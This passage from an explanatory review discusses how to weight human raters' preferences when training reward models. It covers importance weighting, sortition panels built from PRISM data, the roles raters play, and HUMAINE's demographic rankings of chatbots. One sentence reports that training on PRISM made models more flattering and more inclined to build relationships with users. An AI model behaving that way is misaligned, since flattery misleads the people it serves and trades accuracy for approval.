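F1 hardly differed among the four datasets. A shift of at most 15 points changes a yes-or-no answer only for tweets fairly near the cutoff, so a developer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice that the pool was unbalanced.

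PAIR brought no clear gain for hate speech, which raters reported in only about one label in six. Eckman and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the label and the design of the simulation. For example, if 5% of people originally flagged a tweet and the bias is 20 points, the rate for type A raters can only fall to zero, while the rate for type B raters rises to 25%. The balanced population then flags the tweet 12.5% of the time, while an unbalanced pool flags it 8.3% of the time, which is closer to the original 5%. If the researchers scored the models against the original shares, as their formula implies, this could explain why the unbalanced data sometimes gave better calibration than the representative data.

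The results were better when the researchers used only ambiguous tweets, which between 40% and 60% of people had flagged. Shares in this range leave room for the bias to raise or lower them, and raters' backgrounds probably matter most on these tweets. PAIR again improved calibration for offensive language and showed signs of improvement on both measures for hate speech. However, the filtered sets were small, with 267 tweets for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

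### An average that preference data do not have

The published paper includes a correction that matters for preference data. An earlier version said that its calibration measure averaged the errors on individual tweets. Narjes Tahaei noticed that the reported figures were actually the error of the overall average, in which a prediction that is too high on one tweet cancels one that is too low on another. The researchers corrected the description and added the per-tweet results for offensive language in an appendix. The per-tweet error grew with the bias and followed the pattern of the F1 scores, so PAIR seems to have made little difference to it.

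Getting the overall average right is useful for a content filter, because that average roughly determines how much the filter flags. In preference data the average is almost meaningless, because which answer counts as A is arbitrary, so A wins about half the time whoever the raters are. A reward model has to predict the right probability for each pair, and the simulation offers little evidence that PAIR achieves this.

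The simulation also left out the hardest parts of survey weighting. It had only two types of rater, type was the only cause of systematic disagreement, and the researchers knew everyone's type and the population shares. The type B raters in the pool were drawn at random from all type B raters, so nonresponse could not depend on opinion. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and add that they generated only one version of each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

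### Why a weight can disappear

Every tweet in the simulation had labels from both types of rater, who often disagreed, whereas most preference pairs have only one label. If a network is large enough to fit every label in its training data, this difference determines whether weights have a lasting effect.

Suppose one rater with weight $w$ has judged a pair, and let $s$ be the amount by which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The pair adds $-w\log\sigma(s)$ to the loss. For any positive weight, this term falls towards zero as $s$ grows. A network that can raise $s$ on every pair will therefore drive the total loss towards zero and end up assigning a probability close to 1 to every recorded choice, whatever the weights were.

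Now suppose that two raters have judged the same pair. One, with weight $w_1$, chose A, and the other, with weight $w_2$, chose B. If $p$ is the predicted probability that A wins, the pair adds

$$-w_1\log p - w_2\log(1-p)$$

No prediction can fit both labels. The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which means $w_1/p = w_2/(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{w_1}{w_1+w_2}$$

The best prediction is 80% with weights of 4 and 1, and 50% with equal weights. Longer training only brings the network closer to the best prediction for its weights. The table shows how the predictions change in an idealised case where gradient descent starts from 50% and can adjust each pair independently. Training time is in arbitrary units.

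| Training time | One label, weight 1: predicted chance of the chosen answer | One label, weight 4: predicted chance of the chosen answer | Two labels, weight 4 for A and 1 for B: predicted chance of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| 10 | 90% | 97% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 99.90% | 99.97% | 80% |

For the pairs with one label, the weight makes a large difference early on and almost none at the end.

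Several labels on a pair help only if the raters have different weights. If three young graduates split two to one, giving each a weight of 0.35 leaves the best prediction at 67%. Weights can also matter when labels conflict across pairs. If one rater prefers A to B, another B to C and a third C to A, a reward model cannot fit all three, because it gives each answer a single score. The same reasoning applies to DPO, where Sana and colleagues weight each rater in the language model's own loss.

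### Image and text classifiers

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, showed that the effect of weights fades in this way in real networks. They trained an image classifier on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, and weighted one class above the other by factors of up to 256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. After 1,000 epochs, most of the weights had no distinguishable effect. With a majority vote over nine random starts for each weighting, models trained with different weights agreed on 82% of test images. Models with the same weights but different random starts agreed on 78%.

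They then flipped 5% of the labels at random, so that the true classes overlapped. This made little difference, because the network could still memorise every label. Disagreement among people therefore doesn't preserve the effect of the weights if each person labels a different item.

The effect of the weights can take a long time to fade. Byrd and Lipton also trained BERT, a language model, to recognise paraphrases. With the most extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. Developers usually train such a model for three or four epochs, so the weights would still have affected its predictions when training stopped.

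Later theory explains both results. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved for linear models that if some solution fits every label, weights change only the speed of training. If the labels conflict, the weights determine the solution on the conflicting part of the data. The influence of weights on the fitted part can also fade very slowly. Their bound on it is inversely proportional to the logarithm of training time, so going from a thousand steps to a million only halves it.

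Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the shape of the usual loss. A whole-number weight is equivalent to repeating an example, as PAIR does, and repetition does not move the widest-margin boundary between two classes, which standard training tends towards. When the score gap $s$ is large, the logistic loss is close to $e^{-s}$, so a weight of 4 gives $4e^{-s} = e^{-(s-1.39)}$. The weight therefore has the same effect as reducing the gap by 1.39, which matters less as the gaps grow. They propose a loss that falls more slowly, for example as $1/s$. An example with a weight of 4 then needs a gap four times as large to reach the same loss, so the weight still matters when the gaps are large. In tests on images, their loss beat the weighted standard loss by up to 9% in accuracy. However, a developer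 who used it for a reward model would lose the Bradley–Terry interpretation of score gaps as choice probabilities, which depends on the logistic loss.

Some developers adjust the weights during training, raising them for whichever group the model currently serves worst. In *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) analyzed this approach in linear models and very wide networks trained with squared error. They proved that if the weights settle at positive values and training continues for long enough, the final model is still close to one trained without weights.

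Byrd and Lipton found that one form of regularisation, an L2 penalty that discourages large parameters, preserved some of the weights' effect, presumably because it stops the score gaps from growing without limit. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. They were uneasy about relying on the penalty, because the influence of a group's weight then depends on a setting unrelated to the population. Zhai and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the penalty only helps if it is strong enough to make the model fit its training data noticeably worse.

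### What happens early in training

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) studied how weights affect the early part of training. They trained a network on four handwritten digits, with 100 examples each of two digits and ten each of the other two. Without weights, the network could tell the two common digits apart by step 40 but the two rare ones only around step 183. With weights, it had learned all the distinctions more evenly by step 70. Their mathematical model reproduces this order and predicts that weighted and unweighted training eventually lead to the same result.

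Their weights applied to kinds of digit rather than to people. If the result carries over to preference data, a reward model would learn what most raters like first and a small group's distinctive preferences later. Stopping training early without weights could then leave out the small group's preferences, so weights would help most when training stops early.

Training for too long can do harm as well as cancel the effect of the weights. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports that on two datasets, one of faces and one of online comments, accuracy for the worst-served group collapsed during training when researchers weighted the rarer class more heavily or sampled it more often. The paper attributes this to the network overfitting to the few examples that count most. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found similar collapses on the same datasets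 when researchers balanced groups rather than classes. In the pool of 100 raters, the network would be most likely to overfit to labels from the ten older people without degrees, because their weights are by far the largest.

### Reward models usually train for one epoch

Reward models are large enough to memorise their data, but developers usually stop training before that happens. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes a single epoch as common practice, although several research groups have had good results with two or more. In *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere reports that its reward models memorised so much that their performance collapsed in a second epoch on the same data. Cohere therefore trained them for one epoch on about four million lower-quality comparisons and then on about 350,000 higher-quality ones.

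In a single epoch, the network trains on each comparison once, and the weight sets how much that comparison contributes to the update. Single-epoch training resembles the first rows of the table more than the last. The network also has to predict each label before training on it, using what it learned from similar pairs. When raters disagree about similar pairs, their labels push the same parameters in different directions, and the weights affect the net update. Survey weights therefore probably influence a reward model trained in the usual way. It is harder to say how much of the intended correction survives, because that depends on the learning rate, the amount of data and how similar the pairs are.

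Many developers also soften labels, recording a choice as a probability such as 90% instead of a certainty. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) found that on the clearest preferences, a reward model's loss quickly fell to zero with ordinary labels. Softened labels prevented this and improved the model's performance. In *GRAM* (2025), a version of the technique raised a reward model's accuracy from 68.4% to 70.6% on one test and from 82.1% to 83.6% on another.

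Softening might seem to solve the weighting problem as well, since it keeps the loss above zero, but it doesn't. If the softened label is 90%, a pair with one rater adds

$$w\,\big[-0.9\log p - 0.1\log(1-p)\big]$$

to the loss, and the best prediction is 90% for every value of $w$. The weight still multiplies the whole expression and drops out. To have a lasting effect, it has to enter the label itself. For example, if a rater with weight 4 chose A and a rater with weight 1 chose B, the developer can train on that pair with a label of 80%.

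Training on such a label and training on copies of the separate votes should give the same result, and there is some evidence that they do. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared the two approaches on images with many human labels each. With the full set of labels, both had a calibration error of 0.019, compared with 0.082 for training on the majority vote. With only a few labels per image, training on separate labels worked better than averaging them. This is mildly encouraging for PAIR, which also uses separate labels, although the experiment did not involve groups of raters.

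It takes less work to train on majority votes and rescale the model's probabilities afterwards. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (2026) did this for ratings of cyberbullying and closed about half of the gap between the model's predictions and the spread of labels people gave. For preference pairs, a single rescaling would make the model more or less confident but would not change which answer it ranks first, so the order would stay wrong wherever the majority in the pool differs from the majority in the population.

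### Learned weights for Arena votes

The most direct recent evidence that weights can change a reward model comes from weights unrelated to demographics. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) used 155,577 comparisons by visitors to Chatbot Arena and a smaller target set of science, mathematics and coding comparisons, whose labels came from qualified people or automatic checks. Their method starts with equal weights and trains a reward model. It then calculates how the model's loss on the target set would change if each training comparison counted slightly more or less, adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, and repeats.

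The learned weights reduced the loss on separate test comparisons from 0.6631 to 0.5572. Random guessing would give 0.693, so the unweighted model was barely better than chance. When the researchers mixed in votes that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or hostile users, the method lowered the weights of those votes and offset the damage in almost all cases.

Learning the weights takes a lot of computation, so the researchers also trained a simple rule that predicts a comparison's weight from its text. They learned the rule with a reward model of half a billion parameters and then used it to train models of up to seven billion for one epoch. The larger models improved too, even when most of the comparisons were new to the rule. In another test, they chose weights to make the reward model rank chatbots in the same order as the human votes. Across nine sets of chatbots held out from training,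 the median rank correlation rose from 0.83 to 0.95.

These results are consistent with the theory. Except where they state otherwise, Driss and colleagues used 100 extra comparisons to decide when to stop training, so they measured the weights' effect before it had time to fade. Their weighting was also easier than survey weighting. It could favour comparisons about mathematics over comparisons about poetry, which are obviously different, whereas survey weighting has to separate people who may disagree only slightly about the same answer.

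In principle, survey researchers could also use the method. If the target set contained the choices of a small representative sample, the method would give more weight to comparisons that helped predict that sample's preferences, and researchers would not have to decide in advance which demographic traits matter. But any bias in the target set would pass into the weights. If a minority were missing from it, the method could treat that minority's votes much as it treated the bots' votes.

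### Where to spend the labels

For a developer who wants survey weights to keep their effect, the safest approach is to have raters from different groups judge the same pairs. But 30,000 labels cover only 10,000 pairs if each pair is judged three times, and a reward model trained on fewer pairs may generalise less well. A compromise would be to collect repeated labels mainly where groups are likely to disagree, such as on political questions or matters of tone, and single labels for problems with a checkable answer.

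When pairs have only one label, the developer has to rely on early stopping or strong regularisation, and on weights that are not too extreme. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to when to stop training, because it mostly reflects the largest groups in the pool. It would be better to track the reward model's loss on held-out comparisons for each group. The developer can check whether the weights matter by training a second model with them reversed. If the two models score new answers almost identically, either the groups hardly disagree or the weights have had no effect, and the group losses can help to tell which.

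Byrd and Lipton suggest another option, which is to remove examples instead of lowering their weight. When they removed some examples of one class, the effect on the network's predictions lasted, and weighting the loss to compensate did not undo it. A developer could likewise train only on labels from a balanced subset of raters. In the pool of 100, matching the shares that raking produced would mean keeping all ten older raters without degrees and only about 17 of the other 90.

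## Training on a demographically balanced panel of raters

Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), whose weighted loss appeared in the first section, tested both options. They trained language models on the choices of a small panel that roughly matched US adults, and on all raters' choices with and without weights. The models trained on the small panel scored best, but the panel's demographic balance may not be the reason.

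### PRISM

Few datasets allow such a comparison, because most contain little or nothing about the raters. To address this, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the online research platform Prolific for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Each person answered a survey about their age, education, religion, ethnicity and other traits. Most then held six conversations with chatbots: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they live.

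Up to four of 21 models answered each opening message. The participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant couldn't see. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two answers to each later message. This produced 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations. The researchers gave no guidelines about what makes an answer good, so participants scored by their own opinions rather than by a shared rule.

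PRISM is more varied than most preference datasets, but it isn't a representative sample of any country. Half the participants were under 35, 65% were White and 59% had a degree. For the US and UK, Kirk and colleagues recruited samples of about 300 people that roughly matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, but they did not match the samples on education or religion.

Participants also wrote their own prompts, and their backgrounds influenced what they asked about. For example, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people did. Giving older raters more weight therefore changes the mix of subjects in the training data as well as the mix of opinions. People from different groups sometimes asked the same question. Seven religious and seven non-religious participants, for instance, asked some version of whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that people's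 preferences still differed when the question was the same.

### A lottery over balanced panels

Sana and colleagues converted the scores into 57,750 preference pairs from 1,394 raters. They then set quotas for seven traits, based on the US adult population, and looked for panels of 145 people that met every quota to within a tenth of its target. The quotas, like raking targets, applied to each trait separately, not to combinations of traits.

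Many panels can meet such quotas. The researchers chose among them by sortition, the selection of a representative group by lottery, which organisers also use to choose members of citizens' assemblies. Their algorithm, LEXIMIN, assigns each acceptable panel a probability of being drawn. It sets these probabilities to give the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on.

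Suppose the developer wants to draw a panel of 20 from the earlier sections' pool of 100 raters, with exactly 8 young people and 8 graduates. The fairest lottery by LEXIMIN's standard gives each of the ten older raters without degrees a 97% chance of selection and everyone else an 11% chance. The table compares the resulting weights, scaled to average 1, with those from raking.

| | Young, degree | Young, no degree | Older, degree | Older, no degree |
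|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters in the pool | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Chance of selection | 11% | 11% | 11% | 97% |
| Weight from the lottery | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 4.86 |
| Weight from raking | 0.35 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 3.73 |

Both sets of weights meet the targets for age and education, but older people without degrees carry 49% of the total weight under the lottery and 37% under raking. The effective sample size is about 38 with the lottery's weights and 51 with raking. LEXIMIN is designed to be fair to the people in the pool, which can make an estimate less precise. In the earlier example, both sets of weights put support for answer A at 46% because the effects of age and education are additive. When traits interact, two sets of weights that meet every quota can give different results.

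Sana and colleagues used the lottery in two ways. For the Hard Panel, they drew one panel and trained only on its members' 5,737 pairs. For the Soft Panel, they kept all 1,394 raters and weighted each by their chance of selection. Both methods first give every rater equal influence, as in the formula from the first section.

They also proved that the two methods have the same loss on average. Let $L_i$ be rater $i$'s average loss, $\pi_i$ that rater's chance of selection, and $k$ the size of the panel $S$. Averaging the Hard Panel's loss over the lottery gives

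$$\mathbb{E}_S\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i\in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i \pi_i L_i = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i L_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

The first step holds because rater $i$ appears in a fraction $\pi_i$ of the draws. The second holds because every panel has $k$ members, so the selection probabilities $\pi_i$ sum to $k$. The last expression is the Soft Panel's loss.

This equation applies to any one model whose loss is calculated both ways. The loss on one panel is a noisy estimate of the Soft Panel's loss, just as a poll of 145 people is a noisy estimate of public opinion, so training on a single panel won't necessarily produce the same model as training on the weighted data.

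### Scoring the models against a public constitution

The researchers wanted to know which model's behaviour best matched the values of the US public. They used a constitution of 75 clauses from an earlier project, in which about 1,000 US adults had proposed rules for AI and voted on them. The participants were broadly representative by age, gender, income and geography. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, wrote 40 questions for each clause, 3,000 in total.

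Five versions of the Llama language model answered every question. One had no preference training, and the other four were trained with DPO on the Hard Panel, the Soft Panel, the full unweighted data, and PRISM's own US sample. GPT-5.2 ranked the five answers by how well they followed the clause, five times per question, with the answers in a new random order each time. Each score below is the average number of the other four versions that a version beat, shown for Llama models with one, three and eight billion parameters.

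| Training data | Raters | Pairs | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.46 |
| PRISM's US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 2.17 | 2.15 | 2.12 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.01 |
| Full data, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | – | – | 1.78 | 1.74 | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons between the largest models, the model trained on the Soft Panel beat the one trained on unweighted data 52.0% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6% to 53.4%). The Hard Panel model beat the unweighted model 61.8% of the time and the US sample model 57.6% of the time. Six ways of combining the rankings all put the Hard Panel first, but their agreement is not independent confirmation because they used the same 15,000 rankings.

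Sana and colleagues emphasise that the panels' advantage grew with model size. The Soft Panel's lead over the unweighted data rose from 0.04 in the smallest model to 0.08 in the largest. But the unweighted data's lead over no preference training grew much more, from 0.06 to 0.44. Preference training of any kind made more difference to the largest model, so the panels' growing advantage doesn't show that representativeness in particular matters more at larger sizes. The largest model also came from a different Llama release than the other two.

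### Why the Hard Panel did better

Demographic balance is unlikely to explain the Hard Panel's lead, although Sana and colleagues conclude that training on a representative panel brings a model closer to the values of a representative public. They prove that the Soft Panel gives each group the same influence as the Hard Panel does on average, and the Soft Panel draws on ten times as many people. If balance were responsible, the Soft Panel should have gained about as much. Instead, it won 52% of its comparisons with the unweighted data, while the Hard Panel won nearly 62%.

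Only 56 of the Hard Panel's 145 members took part from the US, and 27 from the UK. The quotas covered other traits but not nationality, so a Mexican graduate in her fifties could fill the place of an American one. The researchers allowed this because it made the quotas easier to meet. Even so, the panel did better than PRISM's US sample on a test based on American opinion.

Repetition is a more likely cause. Every model received 3,538 training updates regardless of dataset size, which meant two passes over the full data, about 12 over the US sample and about 20 over the Hard Panel's pairs. The ranking of the datasets follows the number of passes. The starting models had no training in conversation, so many passes over a small dataset may have taught them more about answering questions in general, which a judge would probably reward under almost any clause.

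Sana and colleagues considered a version of this objection. They measured how far training had moved each model's parameters and found that the Hard Panel model had moved further than the two models trained on all the raters. They therefore retrained on the Hard Panel for 2,200 updates and on the US sample for 2,100, which made the change about the same for every dataset. The ranking stayed the same, and the gaps shrank slightly. In the original runs, the model trained on the US sample had changed most but still came second.

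This is good evidence that the size of the change does not explain the result. It doesn't rule out repetition as the cause, because 2,200 updates still amount to about 12 passes over the Hard Panel's data. A better control would be to train a model for the same number of passes on data from 145 raters drawn at random without quotas. If it did as well as the model trained on the Hard Panel, the quotas would not be the cause.

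Luck may also have played a part, since the researchers drew only one panel from the lottery. Their confidence intervals show how much the results could vary with different rankings, but not with a different panel. If opinion on a question is evenly split, a random sample of 145 people has a margin of error of about ±8 percentage points. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew random groups of 100 people from PRISM, the order of the top ten chatbots changed considerably.

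Some theory is more favourable to small panels. *Can a Few Decide for Many?* (Caragiannis, Micha and Peters, 2024) proves that when a panel chooses from a fixed list of options, the panel size needed to reflect the whole population's opinion grows only with the logarithm of the number of options. However, a panel whose choices train a language model has a much larger task, because it shapes answers to questions it never saw.

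The Soft Panel showed a smaller gain but is a fairer test of weighting, because its model made the same number of passes over the same pairs as the unweighted model. But the Soft Panel gives raters equal influence as well as lottery weights, and equal influence alone might have produced some or all of the improvement.

Other details could have pushed the result in either direction. Dividing by each batch's total weight makes a batch of low-weight raters move the model as far as a batch of high-weight raters, which cancels part of the weighting, especially when batches are small. The longer of two answers also won 53.7% of the time. Sana and colleagues reasonably call this advantage too mild to explain the main ranking, but it was larger than the Soft Panel's.

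In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned two years later and talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred a model trained with DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings to the model it started from. A version tailored to each participant's own ratings did only slightly better than the one trained on everyone's. If training on a person's own preferences adds so little, changing the balance between demographic groups should also have little effect, which fits the Soft Panel's result better than the Hard Panel's.

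The comparison is imperfect because the *PRISM-X* models started from a version of Llama that already had conversational training. About 40 pairs per person may also be too few to learn someone's tastes. The study gives some support to using AI judges, since GPT-4o, playing each participant, recovered the overall ranking of the models, although it predicted individual judgments poorly. The study also found that training on PRISM made models wordier, more flattering and more inclined to build a relationship with the user. A constitution might discourage some of these traits even though raters reward them.

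The sortition study was later revised and retitled *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (ICML machine-learning conference, 2026). The new version adds tests of panel sizes, weighting formulas and a second preference dataset, and more cautiously describes sortition as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel still gives the best result on PRISM, but the Soft Panel is more competitive when selecting a panel means discarding a lot of higher-quality data. If so, developers can't assume that a small balanced panel will generally work best.

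### Whose preferences should count

All of these methods need a target population. Sana and colleagues chose US adults, which suited their test, but the choice of target can matter more than the weighting method. In the example from the first section, 70% of raters under 40 prefer answer A, compared with 30% of older raters. The table applies these ratings to three possible targets.

| Target population | Share under 40 | Share who prefer A | Score gap in favour of A |
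|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Users of a chatbot popular with young people | 80% | 62% | 0.49 |
| People claiming a pension with its help | 10% | 34% | −0.66 |

None of these figures is a mistake, and more data would not show which to use.

A national population is a practical target for a panel because censuses and large surveys describe it. There is also an obvious case for using one when a model might affect public life, including people who never use it. But a chatbot with users in a hundred countries has no single nation to match. When Kirk and colleagues ranked the 21 chatbots separately by region, one model rose seven places in Africa compared with its overall rank, another fell seven in Asia, and a third fell four in the US.

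Weighting towards users makes sense if the aim is to please the people who use the product. The developer must then decide whether to count people or conversations. The Soft Panel gives each rater equal influence, so someone who uses a chatbot once a month counts as much as someone who uses it all day. The unweighted loss is closer to counting conversations. The user population also changes, because people who dislike a model's answers may leave.

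The people affected by a model's answers may be neither its users nor typical adults. Ouyang and colleagues suggested accounting for them by giving more weight to raters with a stake in a text. But the affected group changes with the prompt. For example, disabled people have a particular stake in answers about disability benefits, and tenants in answers about evictions. A developer would need to weight the same rater differently on different prompts, and no census counts the people affected by an answer.

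Kirk and colleagues used PRISM to measure how the choice of raters affects different people. They had various groups each choose the chatbot their members rated highest on average, then calculated how well that chatbot suited other people. Larger groups generally made better choices. The choices of 100 men suited the US sample less well than those of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. The choices of 100 White participants suited the US sample slightly better on average than those of a representative 100, but suited non-White participants worse. A developer who cared only about the population average would therefore choose the White group, so that average is not always the right aim.

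No single chatbot pleased everyone. In the US sample, even the most popular one was the top choice in at most 45% of the opening turns where it competed against up to three others. Weighting can determine whose preferences prevail when people disagree, but a single model still has to give everyone the same kind of answer.

### What the raters are for

The right target depends on why the developer asked people. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They may extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to assess. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community believes. Or they may have authority, meaning that their decision binds the developer because of whom they represent. The table gives Coyne's example for each role, with the two kinds of evidence listed separately.

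| Question for the rater | Role | Whom to recruit | Demographic balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | Beside the point |
| Is this medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | Beside the point |
| Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from a popular song? | Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Useful |
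| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline to answer? | Authority | A representative group, chosen at random | Required |

An unrepresentative pool of raters is not a defect when the raters are meant to apply the designers' judgment. InstructGPT's developers preferred contractors who agreed with them, and Coyne considers that consistent with their stated aim. Selecting raters this way would defeat the purpose of a representative panel, because it removes the disagreement the panel is meant to capture. Even on matters of style, a developer may want to know what customers like, and the relevant population is then customers rather than the public.

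For factual questions, expertise matters more than balance, but variety among raters can still help. Coyne argues that people often need to belong to a group to foresee how an answer could harm it. Proportional quotas do little to help find these harms, because a group that makes up 1% of the population would have one or two members on a panel of 145. A developer looking for harms should recruit such groups at well above their share of the population.

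Weighting fits best when raters serve as evidence about a community's views, as respondents do in an opinion poll. A balanced panel is useful here but not strictly necessary, since some people may be good at judging what others find offensive. Coyne recommends keeping the share of raters on each side instead of reducing it to a majority vote, because the developer also wants to learn how opinion is divided.

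A panel must meet a higher standard to make decisions for the public than to produce an estimate, and Sana and colleagues' two methods differ in this respect. In the Soft Panel version of the pool of 100, one person's choices count eight and a half times as much as another's, which is acceptable in an estimate but odd in a decision-making body. Members of the Hard Panel have equal votes, but raters still have unequal chances of joining it, 97% for some and 11% for others.

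Coyne thinks raters can have authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the public and the developer agrees to be bound by their choices. The Hard Panel does not meet these conditions. Its members came from a pool of paid volunteers, most of them from outside the US. They rated answers by how much they liked them, and no developer promised to follow their choices. Sana and colleagues acknowledge that demographic balance is not enough for democratic legitimacy. Coyne also warns that a company could advertise its raters as representatives of the public while keeping control of the important decisions, and so appear to share responsibility for harms when the responsibility is still its own.

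The election example shows how giving raters authority could cause a problem. If a representative panel voted that the model should decline to answer, the model would withhold an established fact. Coyne accepts that the question has a factual answer, but treats whether to give it as a political decision in which the public should have a say. One could let the panel decide only whether the model answers, so that it could never vote for a false answer. People who think a model should always state established facts would still object.

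Most preference data don't separate these questions. A PRISM participant who moves the slider towards "Perfect" may be reacting to an answer's accuracy, tone and politics all at once, and a demographic weight applies to all of them. Coyne recommends collecting separate judgments of each quality, from raters chosen to judge that quality. In the medication example, that would mean asking pharmacists whether the dose is right and a broader sample whether the explanation is easy to follow. This would cost more, and the developer would still have to decide how much each quality counts when the judgments conflict.

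## Multilevel regression and poststratification applied to model comparisons: HUMAINE

PAIR and the Soft Panel of Sana and colleagues change how much each rater's labels count. MRP instead estimates what each group prefers and averages those estimates, weighted by population share. Its closest published use on preference data is HUMAINE, a ranking of 28 chatbots described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. All three researchers work for Prolific, which also supplied PRISM's participants. Prolific sells access to raters, so it would benefit if AI developers decided they needed a more varied pool, but the data are public and others can check the analysis.

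### The comparisons

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK and set targets for 22 groups: three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, three political groups in the US, and five parties in the UK. Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, so small groups gave far more data than they would in a random sample. One person could count towards several groups.

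Participants chose their own subject and sent each message to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or declared a tie, first on four qualities and then overall. The qualities were task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted, and "trust, ethics and safety". This produced 119,890 judgments, five for each of about 24,000 conversations. An algorithm chose which models to compare, favouring pairs whose outcome was hard to predict.

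### Skills and adjustments

The statistical model gives every chatbot $i$ a baseline skill $\theta_i$ and an adjustment $u_i$ for each age, ethnic and political group. For a given rater, chatbot $i$'s advantage over chatbot $j$ is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\Big[(u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{eth}} + u_i^{\text{pol}}) - (u_j^{\text{age}} + u_j^{\text{eth}} + u_j^{\text{pol}})\Big]$$

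where each $u$ is the adjustment for that rater's own group. Dividing by $\sqrt 3$ keeps the combined effect of three traits on the same scale as the effect of one. The three possible outcomes then have probabilities

$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}, \qquad P(j \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{-\eta}}{e^{\eta}+e^{-\eta}+\nu}$$

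Each of the five questions has its own $\nu$, which sets how common ties are. Two equally good chatbots tie with probability $\nu/(2+\nu)$, so a tie rate of 10% corresponds to a $\nu$ of about 0.2, and 65% to about 3.7. Without ties, this is the Bradley–Terry model with the gap doubled.

As in the Xbox poll, partial pooling pulls the adjustments towards zero. The prior for their spread has a small mean, at which one trait would typically move an even contest by about 3 percentage points.

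The last step weights the adjustments by population share:

$$\theta_i^{\text{pop}} = \theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt 3}\left(\sum_a w_a u_{i,a}^{\text{age}} + \sum_e w_e u_{i,e}^{\text{eth}} + \sum_p w_p u_{i,p}^{\text{pol}}\right)$$

Petrova and colleagues describe these shares as census data. Neither country's census has a question about party, so the political shares must come from somewhere else. The researchers use the adjusted skills to calculate each chatbot's expected points in a tournament against the other 27, with half a point for a tie.

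### Age, ethnicity and politics

HUMAINE compared 28 chatbots that were current in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Many of the lower-ranked chatbots were too close to rank reliably.

Preferences differed most by age. A chatbot's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people over 55, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in Britain.

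When chatbots are closely matched, a tiny change in skill can move one of them several places in the ranking, so a shift of 2.8 places need not reflect a large difference of opinion. But the groups supplied similar amounts of data, so chance should have affected all three traits about equally. Age therefore probably matters more than the other two. Older people may have different tastes, or they may have chosen different topics to talk about, as they did in PRISM.

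Participants declared a tie in 10% of their overall judgments but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Either the chatbots were about equally trustworthy or ordinary conversations gave little evidence of any difference. The second explanation is plausible, since 71.5% of the conversations were requests for information. If the interface had forced a choice, most of the recorded preferences about trust would have come from people who saw no difference.

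### Two departures from textbook MRP

HUMAINE weights each trait separately instead of weighting every cell. Both methods give the same average skills if the adjustments for each trait are additive. The risk is that the model assumes they are, so it cannot represent a chatbot that appeals to older Greens but not particularly to older people or to Greens in general.

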